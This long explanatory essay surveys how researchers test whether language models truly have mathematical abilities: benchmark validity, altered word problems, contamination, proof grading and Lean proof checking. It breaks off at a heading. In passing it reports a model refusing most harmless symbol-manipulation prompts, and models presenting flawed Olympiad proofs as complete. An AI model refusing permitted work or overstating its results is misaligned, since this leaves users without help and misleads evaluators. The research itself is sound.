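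A mathematics test can make mundane demands besides the mathematics itself. A grading program may fail to find the answer because the model wrote it in the wrong format. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, found that 21% required a structured output format, which can be difficult in itself. A model can also reach its token limit before it finishes a long proof.

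A model can also make mistakes by chance, because the program usually picks each token partly at random. If a model gets each step of a calculation right with probability 0.999, its chance of completing a thousand steps without a mistake is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. It would fail almost two times in three even though its method was correct.

For reasons like these, *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) looks for weaknesses that persist across groups of similar items, and treats a single failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis.

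Researchers can test these explanations, which a model's defenders could otherwise use to excuse any failure. If the format caused the failure, the model should succeed in another format. If the model slipped, it should usually succeed when it tries again, and its errors should be scattered. A model that never learned to carry will instead fail consistently on sums that require carrying.

### Right answers that are no evidence of ability

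A system can also perform well without having the competence being tested. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin describe a man called Kevin who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake. He may have seen these vases before and memorized which were which, or he may be sorting them by condition, and the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. In either case, his right answers don't show that he can detect forgeries.

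In their arithmetic example, a user tells a model to output 57 whatever it is asked, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model prints 57, which is correct, but no one would take this as evidence that it can add.

Harding and Sharadin propose a definition to deal with both kinds of error. They say a model is able to do a task if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at that task. "Directed at" means something like "trying", but without assuming that models have intentions. To check whether an output is directed at a task, a researcher changes the question. If the model is adding 23 + 34, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer from 57 to 58, and replacing "+" with "plus" should leave it at 57. A model told to print 57 fails the first check, and one told to print a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second.

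The words "there are conditions" mean that a model can fail under some conditions and still have the ability. For example, a model that gets a sum wrong when it must answer at once, but right when it can write out the steps, has the ability. Harding and Sharadin count the prompt and the method of picking tokens as conditions, and identify the model with the function that its parameters compute. But when the surrounding software becomes complex enough, they would treat the model and software together as a new model. On this view, ProofCouncil is a different system from GPT-6 Astra, the model that runs inside it.

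Knowing that a model has an ability in this sense may not tell us how it produces its answers. Harding and Sharadin grant that if Kevin's rule of thumb gave the right answer for every vase, we could fairly say that he can detect forgeries. Likewise, a model that looks only at the last digit would be able to recognize even numbers in decimal notation. Their check can expose a shortcut if someone thinks of a change that makes the shortcut fail, but it cannot distinguish between two processes that give the same answers in all conditions. They write that researchers may have to look inside the model and intervene on its representations in those cases.

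### What a mathematics test measures

Psychologists use the term construct for an attribute they can't observe directly, such as anxiety or reasoning ability. A test has construct validity to the degree that its scores support claims about the construct. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl developed the idea in 1955, and later researchers distinguish several kinds of validity within it.

A hypothetical benchmark consists of a hundred sums like 1/3 + 1/4, and its makers describe it as a test of whether models understand fractions. It has face validity because it looks like a test of fractions. Its content validity is poor because it leaves out comparing fractions, dividing them and placing them on a number line. It has predictive validity if models that do well on it later do well at tasks such as scaling recipes, and ecological validity if its questions resemble those that users ask. It has convergent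 validity if its scores correlate with scores on other fraction tests, and discriminant validity if they correlate more weakly with scores on unrelated subjects such as history.

Bean and colleagues examined how well the makers of published benchmarks deal with these matters. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, dating from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model narrowed these to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 papers and answered 21 questions about each.

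Most of the papers (78%) defined what their benchmark was supposed to measure, but almost half of those definitions were of contested concepts. Only 53% gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used a statistical test or an estimate of uncertainty to compare results. At least 81% scored some answers by exact match, which gives a correct answer the same mark however the model reached it. These percentages are somewhat rough, because a second expert reviewed only 46 of the papers and agreement between the two experts was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The review also omits benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

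The AIME, an American school contest, forbids calculators, so its problem writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. A benchmark made of AIME problems is therefore a poor test of how a model handles awkward numbers, even if the problems are hard in other ways.

The other example is GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems, which its makers present as a test of multi-step mathematical reasoning. Bean and colleagues judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics, although contamination has probably raised scores over time. They are more doubtful that the scores show logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. They suggest letting the model answer with an expression for a program to evaluate, so that an arithmetic mistake does not count as a reasoning mistake. For the flower problem, a good answer would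 be (5 × 4 − 20 + 10) ÷ 2, while the shortcut from that problem would produce (20 − 10) ÷ 2. The program would mark both the same because both equal 5, but someone reading the expressions could tell them apart.

The review assesses tests, so it offers no direct evidence about what any model represents. It does show that many scores are published without an argument that they measure an ability, and a claim about internal states needs more support than a claim about ability.

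### Whether the scores fit together

There is disagreement about what it would mean for even a well-made benchmark to measure a capability. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three answers from the philosophy of psychology.

The most demanding account of measurement is the causal one proposed by the psychologist Denny Borsboom. It holds that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists in whatever takes the test and differences in it cause differences in the score. A thermometer measures temperature in this sense, because warmth makes the liquid rise. If benchmarks met this standard for a mathematical concept, a score would measure something inside the model. Freiesleben thinks the standard is too hard to meet at present, since researchers have mostly found internal mechanisms for narrow behaviours,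 such as addition, and not for anything as broad as reasoning.

Under Samuel Messick and Michael Kane's inferential account, the evidence must support the conclusions people draw from a score and the uses they make of it. A school might ask, for example, whether a score justifies letting a model mark homework. Freiesleben objects that this account leaves unclear what the test measures.

Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's original idea, the nomological network. This is a set of expected relations between a construct, other constructs and observable things, and the construct gets its meaning from these relations. To apply the idea to reasoning, researchers would first specify the relations. Freiesleben takes them from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading theory of human cognitive abilities, in which reasoning is related to working memory, and adds that reasoning should be only weakly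 related to emotional intelligence.

They would then build a benchmark for each narrow task that belongs to reasoning, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 with 21, and combine the results into a weighted average. They would check across many models whether the averages for reasoning, memory and so on correlate as the web implies. If not, they would have to revise something.

When scores don't fit a theory of the abilities being tested, it is hard to decide whether to revise the tests or the theory. Freiesleben mentions studies in which language models seem to score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. The tests may be bad, or reasoning may depend on memory differently in a model than in a person. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because benchmark design is still immature. The paper is conceptual and reports no data, so it does not show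 that any existing benchmark would meet its criteria.

This approach is designed to avoid claims about internal causes. Freiesleben argues that such causes, if they exist, should produce correlations, so failing to find the correlations would count against a claimed capability. Finding them supports using a word like "reasoning" for the model's behaviour, but does not show that one internal state produces the scores, because correlations can have other sources.

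One such source is the size of the model. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 multiple-choice tasks from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. The tasks include counting objects, evaluating logical expressions and detecting sarcasm. Kearns used factor analysis, a method psychologists apply to intelligence tests:

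$$x = Lf + e$$

Here x is the list of a model's scores, f is a shorter list of hidden abilities called factors, L measures how strongly each score depends on each factor, and e is error. For instance, a model's score on a fractions test might be 0.8 times its mathematical ability plus 0.1 times its reading ability, plus error specific to that test.

Kearns uses two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath, to explain what such an analysis should find. If both measure mathematical skill, models that score above average on one should tend to score above average on the other. But if MATH scores correlate just as closely with geography scores, the evidence suggests a general ability to do well on benchmarks and gives no reason to infer a separate mathematical ability.

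The standard analysis of the 19 tasks came close to this second outcome. A single factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and models with more parameters scored higher on it. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies correlate for a similar reason. Both increase with age, so their correlation is not evidence of a shared underlying ability.

Kearns then included size in the analysis and replaced the straight-line relations with S-shaped curves, which level off at 100% and, because the tasks are multiple-choice, at the score expected from guessing. Three factors, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%, replaced the dominant one. Kearns concludes that the general factor had mostly reflected size. But a version in the thesis that used the curves without size produced almost the same three factors, so the change of curve may explain most of the difference. Kearns also used the new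 factors to predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. The errors were smaller on average than with an earlier method, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Kearns makes no causal claim, but suggests that intervening on a network's circuits could test one. Another reason not to read the factors as parts of a model is that they describe how thousands of models differ from one another, which doesn't show what happens inside any one of them.

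High scores create a practical problem for both approaches, because both rely on correlations, which require scores to vary. If every leading model scores between 97% and 100% on two mathematics tests, the small remaining differences may be mostly slips and marking errors. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that the full transcripts of such tests still contain information about which models are more capable, and that in some domains this information is found in the models' reasoning and tool use. But transcripts are model output, so they too are evidence about abilities.

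*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, lists five sources of evidence for validity: the content of a test, the processes by which test-takers respond, the internal structure of the scores, their relations to other variables, and the consequences of using them. Bean and colleagues' review of benchmarks mainly covers content and relations to other tests, and Freiesleben and Kearns add internal structure. Only evidence about response processes concerns what happens between question and answer. Examiners can collect it from students by asking them to think aloud. A model's written steps are a rough equivalent, but they may not match the computation that produced them, so the more direct evidence comes from activations and interventions.

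Lin warns that good statistics don't establish what, if anything, a score refers to in the model. Lin's example is a model that agrees with the statement "I worry about the future". Anxiety in people presupposes a lasting self and a body that can come to harm, and no one has shown that language models have these. Mathematics is an easier case, since adding two numbers does not presuppose a body or a self. But Lin's warning still applies, because a perfect score in addition may refer to a representation of quantities or to a set of rules for digits.

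### How far one result should move an estimate

The arguments about misleading successes and failures can be put into numbers. The numbers below are purely illustrative.

Suppose that a model either represents the quantities in school word problems or uses a shortcut, such as combining the numbers in whatever way the wording suggests. Call these possibilities R and S, and start at even odds. On an ordinary test, a model that represents the quantities passes with probability 0.95, and one that uses the shortcut passes with probability 0.8. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of R after a pass is

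$$P(R \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 0.54$$

So a pass raises the estimate only from 50% to 54%. Suppose the researchers then write a second test that a model using the shortcut passes only 20% of the time.

| Result | Probability if the model represents the quantities | Probability if it uses the shortcut | Estimate for representation, starting from 50% |
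|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on the ordinary test | 0.95 | 0.80 | 54% |
| Pass on the second test | 0.95 | 0.20 | 83% |
| Failure on the second test | 0.05 | 0.80 | 6% |
| Failure on the second test, if format, length and slips also cause failures | 0.40 | 0.80 | 33% |

The first two rows show that the model's performance matters less than how poorly the shortcut would have performed. The last two rows involve the same failure, but it is much weaker evidence against the right representation when a model that has it would still fail 40% of the time for unrelated reasons. These unrelated failures also weaken the evidence from a pass, though by less. If a model with the right representation passes 60% of the time instead of 95%, a pass on the second test raises the estimate to 75% instead of 83%.

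A series of ordinary tests usually cannot replace one good test, because the results are rarely independent. Ten independent passes on tests like the first would raise the estimate to about 85%. But a shortcut that works on one set of school problems will probably work on the next, since both sets use similar wording, and then the tenth pass adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who initially gives representation only a 10% chance would reach 35% after a pass on the second test, and could reasonably remain sceptical. This is one reason people can disagree about what the same score shows.

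The figure of 0.2 is the weakest part of the calculation, because researchers can't know how often a shortcut passes without knowing what the shortcut is. The second test is strong evidence against the shortcut they had in mind, but a model may use one that nobody has thought of and that passes the second test as easily as the first.

### What a wide range of right answers rules out

A model that reliably adds numbers of up to twenty digits can't be doing it purely by recalling stored sums. Simple arithmetic shows this without any knowledge of how the model works. A full table of these sums, the arithmetical version of Block's machine, would need 10⁴⁰ entries. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters. Even if each could store a complete sum, the model would hold only 10¹² sums, or one in every 10²⁸. The chance that a test of a hundred random sums would include any of them is about 10⁻²⁶.

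The test does not have to be long. A model that could correctly add 97% of all pairs of numbers would answer a hundred random sums without an error less than 5% of the time, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048. A perfect score on a hundred random sums is therefore good evidence that the true success rate is higher than 97%.

Choosing test problems at random also exposes many shortcuts. A model that adds each column separately and ignores carries gets 12 + 34 right, and it could do well on a test made of sums without carries. Two random digits add to nine or less 55% of the time. If the numbers had twenty digits, the model would be right only when this happened in every column, which has a probability of 0.55²⁰, or about six in a million.

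Other faults are much harder to catch. Suppose a model carries correctly except when a carry has to pass through six or more columns that each add to nine, as in 99,999,999 + 1. It would be wrong on only about six random pairs in a million. A hundred random sums would almost certainly miss the fault, so to find it someone has to suspect it and choose sums that test for it. Kripke's sceptic relied on rules like this one, which differ from addition only in untested cases, though this one is much less contrived than quus.

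Even a model that added all 10⁴⁰ pairs correctly could be using any of several methods. It might work from right to left and carry, split the numbers into blocks of three digits, or convert them to binary, add them and convert the result back. A method can also include a small table. The right-to-left method needs only a table of 200 entries, one for each combination of two digits with or without a carry, and a rule for moving from column to column. The counting argument rules out a table of whole sums, but it does not show which of the other methods the model uses. Researchers have trained small networks that are equally accurate but calculate in different ways.

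Yetman considers a subtler version of the look-up view, on which a language model retrieves answers approximately. For example, a program that translates English into French might sort words by the pairs of letters they contain. If it has no entry for "kitty", it gives the French for "kitten", because "kitty" shares more pairs with "kitten" than with "cat". Yetman replies that this still involves representation, because sorting inputs by their features requires stored stand-ins for those features.

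A model that did arithmetic by retrieval could not rely on rough resemblance, because 48,614 + 1 and 48,615 + 1 look almost the same but have different answers. It would have to sort numbers by features that affect the result, such as their digits, and by Yetman's reasoning it would then represent those features. But they might be features only of numerals, just as the translation program represents pairs of letters but has nothing that stands for cats.

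## Experiments that alter problems set in ordinary language

Anyone can test addition with a hundred random sums, but good word problems take more work to produce. Researchers therefore usually take problems that already exist and alter them. In a perturbation test, they change one feature of each problem and compare a model's accuracy before and after:

$$\Delta = \text{accuracy on the altered problems} - \text{accuracy on the originals}$$

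If the model relies on the feature, Δ should be well below zero. Harding and Sharadin's check on 23 + 34 works the same way, but a perturbation test applies it to a whole benchmark. The altered problems must otherwise be as hard as the originals, and most disputes about these tests are about whether they are.

### Four ways to change a problem

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) includes a problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, for a total of 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. The table shows four ways to alter this problem, of which only the third comes from the paper.

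| Change | Right answer | Hypothesis it tests | Answer if the hypothesis is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names: Amina picks plums | 190 | The model recalls the answer from the exact wording | Unpredictable, since nothing matches |
| New numbers: 37 on Friday, 52 on Saturday | 163 | The model recalls the answer from the type of story | 190 |
| Irrelevant clause: five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average | 190 | The model turns every number into a calculation | 185 |
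| New method needed: Sunday's kiwis are half the total for the three days | 204 | The model repeats the usual steps for such problems | 153 |

In the last version, Sunday's kiwis are half of a total that includes them. The 44 + 58 = 102 kiwis from the earlier days are therefore the other half, and the total is 204. The usual steps are to work out Sunday's number from the earlier days and then add. Here they give half of 102, or 51, for Sunday and an incorrect total of 153.

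A model can use a fairly shallow method to pass the tests that change names and numbers. It could have learned a template for fruit-picking stories and put each number into a slot. This method fails when the problem includes an irrelevant number or needs a different template.

### Newly written problems

The most direct way to rule out recall is to write new problems. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 problems, called GSM1k, to match the school word problems in GSM8K. The new problems matched the old ones in number of steps and size of answers. To compare difficulty, the researchers tested both sets on people, who solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes. Other people correctly picked the one new problem among five 22% of the time, compared with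 the 20% expected from guessing.

The models whose scores fell most did about 8 percentage points worse on the new problems. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower on them, while the leading models of the time dropped little or not at all. Even Phi-2, a small model that lost 6 points, solved over half of the new problems, which it can't have memorized.

To see whether memorization explained the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured how probable each model found the text of the GSM8K test:

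$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here c is the number of characters, and pre-training maximizes the sum, so text from the training data should score higher. Models that assigned higher probability to the test text tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the text a relatively low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that contamination is only part of the cause. Developers may also have collected training problems that resemble the benchmark, or released whichever version of a model scored best on it.

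Contamination is difficult to measure without access to the training data. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, and found 13.8% of them online with their answers. They also hid a word or a wrong option in each question and asked six models to restore it, which produced signs of memorization for 72.5% of questions. The second figure is probably too high, because a model can often guess a missing word from context without having memorized the question. When they reworded a sample of questions, accuracy in mathematics fell by 5 percentage points, but the sample had only about 17 mathematics questions, so the drop amounts to less than one question per model.

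### New names and new numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues chose 100 problems from GSM8K and turned each into a template with slots for names and numbers. They filled each template in 50 ways to make 5,000 problems, and tested 25 models. They also made versions with extra relevant clauses and versions with one irrelevant clause. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

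| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-27b | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the numbers in a problem lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating steps from their training data rather than reasoning formally.

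For new names and numbers, the drops are too small to support this conclusion. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, point out that a score on 100 questions is imprecise. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, the number of right answers has variance 100p(1 − p). For Phi-3.5-mini's score of 88, this gives a standard deviation of about 3.2 and a 95% interval from roughly 80 to 93, which includes its later score of 82.1. Tested one at a time, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one, Llama3-8b, did significantly better. Even this count is uncertain, because one of the entries in the original results may be a copying error. They list the same score, 74.6%, for Llama3-8b and its instruction-tuned version, although the two differ by 13 points on the original problems.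 Taken together, the models show a decline, but the evidence for it is weak.

The new problems were also harder to calculate. In one template, the original problem has 62 toys, but the new versions have between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often Phi-3.5-mini makes mistakes when adding numbers of different lengths. From this they estimated that it would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with the new numbers and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. This 4.5-point difference is most of the model's observed 5.9-point drop, though the estimate comes from a single template. For an instruction-tuned Llama model, the same change made only a 0.8-point difference.

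In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not significant on their critics' assumptions, but reject the assumption that success on a question is a matter of probability. In their view, an ideal reasoner who has understood a question would solve every version of it. Even if that is true, a model can fall short of this ideal because of occasional errors in addition, which are not evidence that it is copying remembered steps.

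Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and analyzed the results with a statistical model that allows some templates to be harder than others. Only eight models' scores changed significantly. The new problems contained larger numbers, and accounting for this removed the effect in four of the eight.

Długosz and colleagues then varied the prompt to find out why the models' scores dropped. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a Python function and left the calculation to the computer, so its difficulty was probably arithmetic. Gemma-2b's disappeared when the worked examples in the prompt listed the given quantities first, which suggests that it had trouble keeping track of what each number referred to. They found a better explanation than reliance on learned patterns for all but two models. They tested no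 model above 30 billion parameters, so these explanations may not apply to larger ones.

### Irrelevant clauses

The statistical objections don't apply to the results with irrelevant clauses, since all 25 models did significantly worse when these were included. In the kiwi problem, both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. In another problem, the task was to find what a customer should pay now, and OpenAI's o1-preview took 10% off because the text included the fact that prices had been 10% lower the year before. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause did not generally help, though a few weaker models improved a lot.

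But some of the clauses may not have been irrelevant. Apple did not release this part of the data, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), an online replication, used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 new clauses. With all of them included, scores fell by almost as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then classified only 117 of them as clearly irrelevant to the answer. In one of these, four of the boys in a problem were siblings of some of the girls. In a rejected clause, three of a basketball player's baskets had later been reclassified as two-pointers, which a careful reader might take into account. On the 117 clear cases, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no drop.

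GPT-4o is the most informative case because the replication used the version that was current when the original paper came out. Its drop almost disappeared even though the model was the same, so better models can't be the explanation. Either the original clauses were often ambiguous, or the sorting left only easy ones. The second possibility is serious because a language model did the sorting and may have kept only clauses that language models easily ignore. When Claude Opus 4.6 sorted the clauses instead, it kept 36% rather than 12%, and agreement between the two sorters was poor, but the drops were still close to zero.

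Some of the original mistakes are also hard to excuse as the result of ambiguous wording, because a small kiwi still counts as a kiwi and last year's prices don't affect what a customer pays now.

### Problems that defeat the usual method

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) made the most demanding of the four changes in *MATH-Perturb*. Twelve doctoral students took 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a benchmark drawn from American school contests, and made a simple edit and a hard edit of each. The original method still worked after the simple edit but not after the hard one, which changed as few words as possible. The models were not allowed to use Python, because a short search program would have solved many of the problems.

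Simple edits made little difference to the better models. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3% on the original problems, 95.0% after simple edits and 78.5% after hard ones. GPT-4o scored 67.0%, 62.0% and 39.4%. Most of the 18 models lost between 10 and 25 percentage points on the hard versions.

Part of that loss is expected, because the new problems need harder mathematics. The mistakes are better evidence than the size of the loss. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three of them are chosen at random, and the task is to find the probability that the three are sitting in a row. There are 120 possible groups of three, and 10 of them are in a row, so the probability is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. This gives 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices. The second presenter can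 be any of the ten people, with the two neighbours in either order, so 20 choices qualify and the probability is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

Huang and colleagues examined 20 of each model's errors and estimated that this kind of memorization caused 40% of o1-mini's mistakes and 25% of Claude's. These figures are rough, but they suggest a shortcut that tests with new numbers can't detect. The models had apparently learned a valid method and then used it without checking whether it applied.

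### How far the drops have shrunk

Small changes lower the scores of the strongest models of 2026 much less. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) rewrites contest problems in 13 ways, most of which change how the text looks but not the mathematics. GPT-5.4's score fell by an average of 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%, while models with openly available parameters lost far more. In one format, the words follow a winding path across the page. On the same problems, Gemini scored 99% when the path ran horizontally and 65% when it ran vertically.

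Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 52% on average, largely because it refused to process most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Clearly irrelevant clauses had lowered the same model's score by almost nothing. A refusal is scored zero, like a wrong answer, but it is weak evidence about the model's mathematical ability. Gemini's trouble with vertical text may also come from difficulty reading the text rather than difficulty with the mathematics.

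*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies seven kinds of change, each at increasing strength, to the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic. Only GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model tested, collapsed when the problems contained distracting material. The newer o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not, and the stronger models also handled most changes of format and wording.

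There are two reasons to be careful with the recent scores. First, the GSM-Symbolic problems have been public since 2024, so newer models may have trained on them. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), which tests Claude Haiku 4.5 on these problems, acknowledges that its results might reflect familiarity with the data. Second, none of these newer studies repeats the hard edits of MATH-Perturb, so they show that models handle surface changes to a problem better, but not how often current models apply a familiar method where it fails.

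### Stating a concept and applying it

A model might also state a definition correctly without being able to use it. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as a rhyme scheme or a dominant strategy. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to sort examples from non-examples, produce an example, and edit one.

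The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. The "potemkin rate" is the share of failures that follow a correct definition, scaled so that 1 means no better than chance:

$$\text{potemkin rate} = \frac{1 - a}{1 - c}$$

Here a is accuracy on the task and c is the accuracy of guessing. The rate was 0.55 for sorting and 0.40 for both producing and editing examples.

The sorting figure of 0.55 means that the models sorted about 72% of the examples correctly, because the formula doubles the error rate to account for guessing, which gets half of the yes-or-no questions right. The paper's larger claim assumes that people who can define a concept can normally use it. Teachers know many exceptions, such as Avigad's student who recites the definition of a group without understanding it. Still, a failure rate of 40% after a correct definition is high, and on Avigad's account it is direct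 evidence that the models lacked part of the bundle of abilities. Most of the concepts were not mathematical and the models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages can't be applied to current models doing mathematics.

Another experiment shows that models can sometimes apply a rule they know only from a description. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages with very unusual rules, gave no examples, and asked models for text that followed the rules. Following familiar word patterns would often have produced the wrong output. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and some translations matched the answer key exactly, though some models did much better than others. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that such abstraction occurs, and they do not identify the internal states behind it.

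### Right answers and sound proofs

Tests that grade only the final answer don't check whether the written argument is valid. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it equals 1,681, which is 41². Someone who checks a few cases and wrongly concludes that the formula always gives primes will still answer many questions about it correctly.

In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had experts grade language models' full solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, soon after the contest. Several of the models already did well in contests that ask only for a number, but here Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the points and every other model earned less than 5%. The models typically skipped steps, made unjustified assumptions or based general claims on a few small cases, yet they usually presented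 their solutions as complete.

The models' flawed proofs showed that a high final-answer score was poor evidence of the ability to write a proof. They were weaker evidence that the models lacked the relevant mathematics, because developers had mostly rewarded the models for final answers, and such training does little to teach a model to justify each step.

The gap has since closed for the best systems on school Olympiad problems, as RedNote's perfect score shows, and reviewers accepted most of GPT-6 Astra's solutions to the First Proof research problems. For other models and other kinds of problem, a right answer may still come with an unsound argument. Amjad and colleagues list checking individual steps as an unsolved problem in evaluation.

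### Routine calculation and search

*A Fragile Number Sense* (Rahman and Mishra, 2025) compared problems that have a known procedure with problems that require the solver to look for one. It used 100 problems in four groups of 25: basic arithmetic, advanced operations such as logarithms, deciding whether a number is prime, and the game of 24, in which players combine four numbers with the basic operations to make 24. For example, 2, 4, 6 and 6 can be combined as (6 + 2 − 4) × 6.

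All five models scored at least 86% on basic arithmetic. In the game of 24, which uses only basic arithmetic, OpenAI's o1 scored 73% and the other four scored below 50%. In June 2025, three newer reasoning models played the game without access to code. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 86% of the easier games and 65% of the harder ones, while OpenAI's o3 solved 85% and 22%. Rahman and Mishra conclude that the models could carry out known algorithms but lacked the number sense that guides a person's search for a solution.

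The results could also reflect mistakes made while searching through many possible expressions. Four numbers allow at most 7,680 expressions (24 orders, 64 choices of operations and 5 ways of placing brackets). A model that can't run code has to write out its attempts one by one, and the chance of a slip grows with each. The study also gave the models 25 games at once, and a model that wrongly labeled one game impossible became more likely to label later ones impossible. This seems to reflect the influence of the model's own earlier text more than a missing sense of number.

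The results on prime numbers provide clearer evidence of a shortcut. Mersenne primes are primes of the form 2^p − 1, such as 2³¹ − 1, and many texts mention them. The models handled these well whatever their size, but often mistook 2²⁷ − 1, which is divisible by 7, and 2²⁹ − 1, which is divisible by 233, for primes. The models seem to have judged these two numbers by the form of the expression.

Rahman and Mishra expected search to remain difficult for models. That prediction has not held for models in general, because some have since proved open conjectures, which nobody can do by carrying out a known procedure. The distinction between calculation and search is still useful for interpreting a score, because success at each is evidence of a different ability.

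### What an unchanged score rules out

If a model solves the kiwi problem equally well whether it is about Oliver or Amina, its success doesn't depend on the name, and recall of the exact wording can't explain it. Each further change that leaves the answers right rules out another cue. Such results are evidence that the model's behaviour is robust in Yetman's sense, and robustness is one of his four conditions for a representation.

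Researchers need to compare results on individual problems to tell whether altering the problems affected a model. A model that scores 90 out of 100 before and after a change may have failed a different ten problems each time, which would mean the change did affect it. An unchanged answer also doesn't show that the model ignores what was changed, because it might recall the answer when the wording is familiar and calculate it when the wording is new.

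Several internal methods would also give correct answers after the same changes. A model could fill in a learned template, translate the story into an equation, or keep a running total of kiwis from day to day. All three give 190 for Amina and 163 with the new numbers. The harder changes rule out a single fixed template, which fails when Sunday's kiwis are half the total, but a model with enough templates could still pass.

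Wrong answers are similarly ambiguous. A model that answers 185 may have subtracted the five because subtraction usually follows such wording, or because it took the clause as a hint that small kiwis don't count. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) notes that the studies of irrelevant clauses examine only behaviour, and investigates which components inside a model are responsible when such a clause leads it to a wrong answer.

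## Formal proofs: what a proof checker certifies and what rewritten theorems reveal

Critics of the altered word problems questioned whether the extra clauses were irrelevant and whether the new versions were no harder. Formal languages partly address these doubts because a proof checker can also verify that two statements are equivalent.

### How Lean checks a proof

A three-line proof is enough to show the procedure:

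```
example (a b : ℕ) (h : a = 2 * b) : a + a = 4 * b := by
  rw [h]
  ring
```

The first line is the statement. It says that if a and b are natural numbers and a = 2b, then a + a = 4b. The letter h is a name for the assumption a = 2b. Lean turns the statement into a proof state, which lists what one may assume and, after the sign ⊢, the goal that remains to be proved:

```
a b : ℕ
h : a = 2 * b
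⊢ a + a = 4 * b
```

The other two lines are tactics, commands that change the proof state. `rw [h]` uses h to replace a with 2b, so the goal becomes 2b + 2b = 4b. `ring` proves equations that follow from the ordinary rules of algebra, including this one. It could not have proved the original goal by itself, because a + a = 4b is not true for every a and b.

In *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (2026), Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues write this process as a chain of functions. If L(T) is the initial state of theorem T, the tactics t₁ to t_k prove T when

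$$(t_k \circ \cdots \circ t_1)(\mathcal{L}(T)) = \varnothing$$

where ∅ is the state with no goals left. Lean also builds a complete low-level proof from the tactics, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks every inference in it. A bug in `ring` might therefore make a good proof fail, but the kernel should still reject a bad one.

### What acceptance certifies

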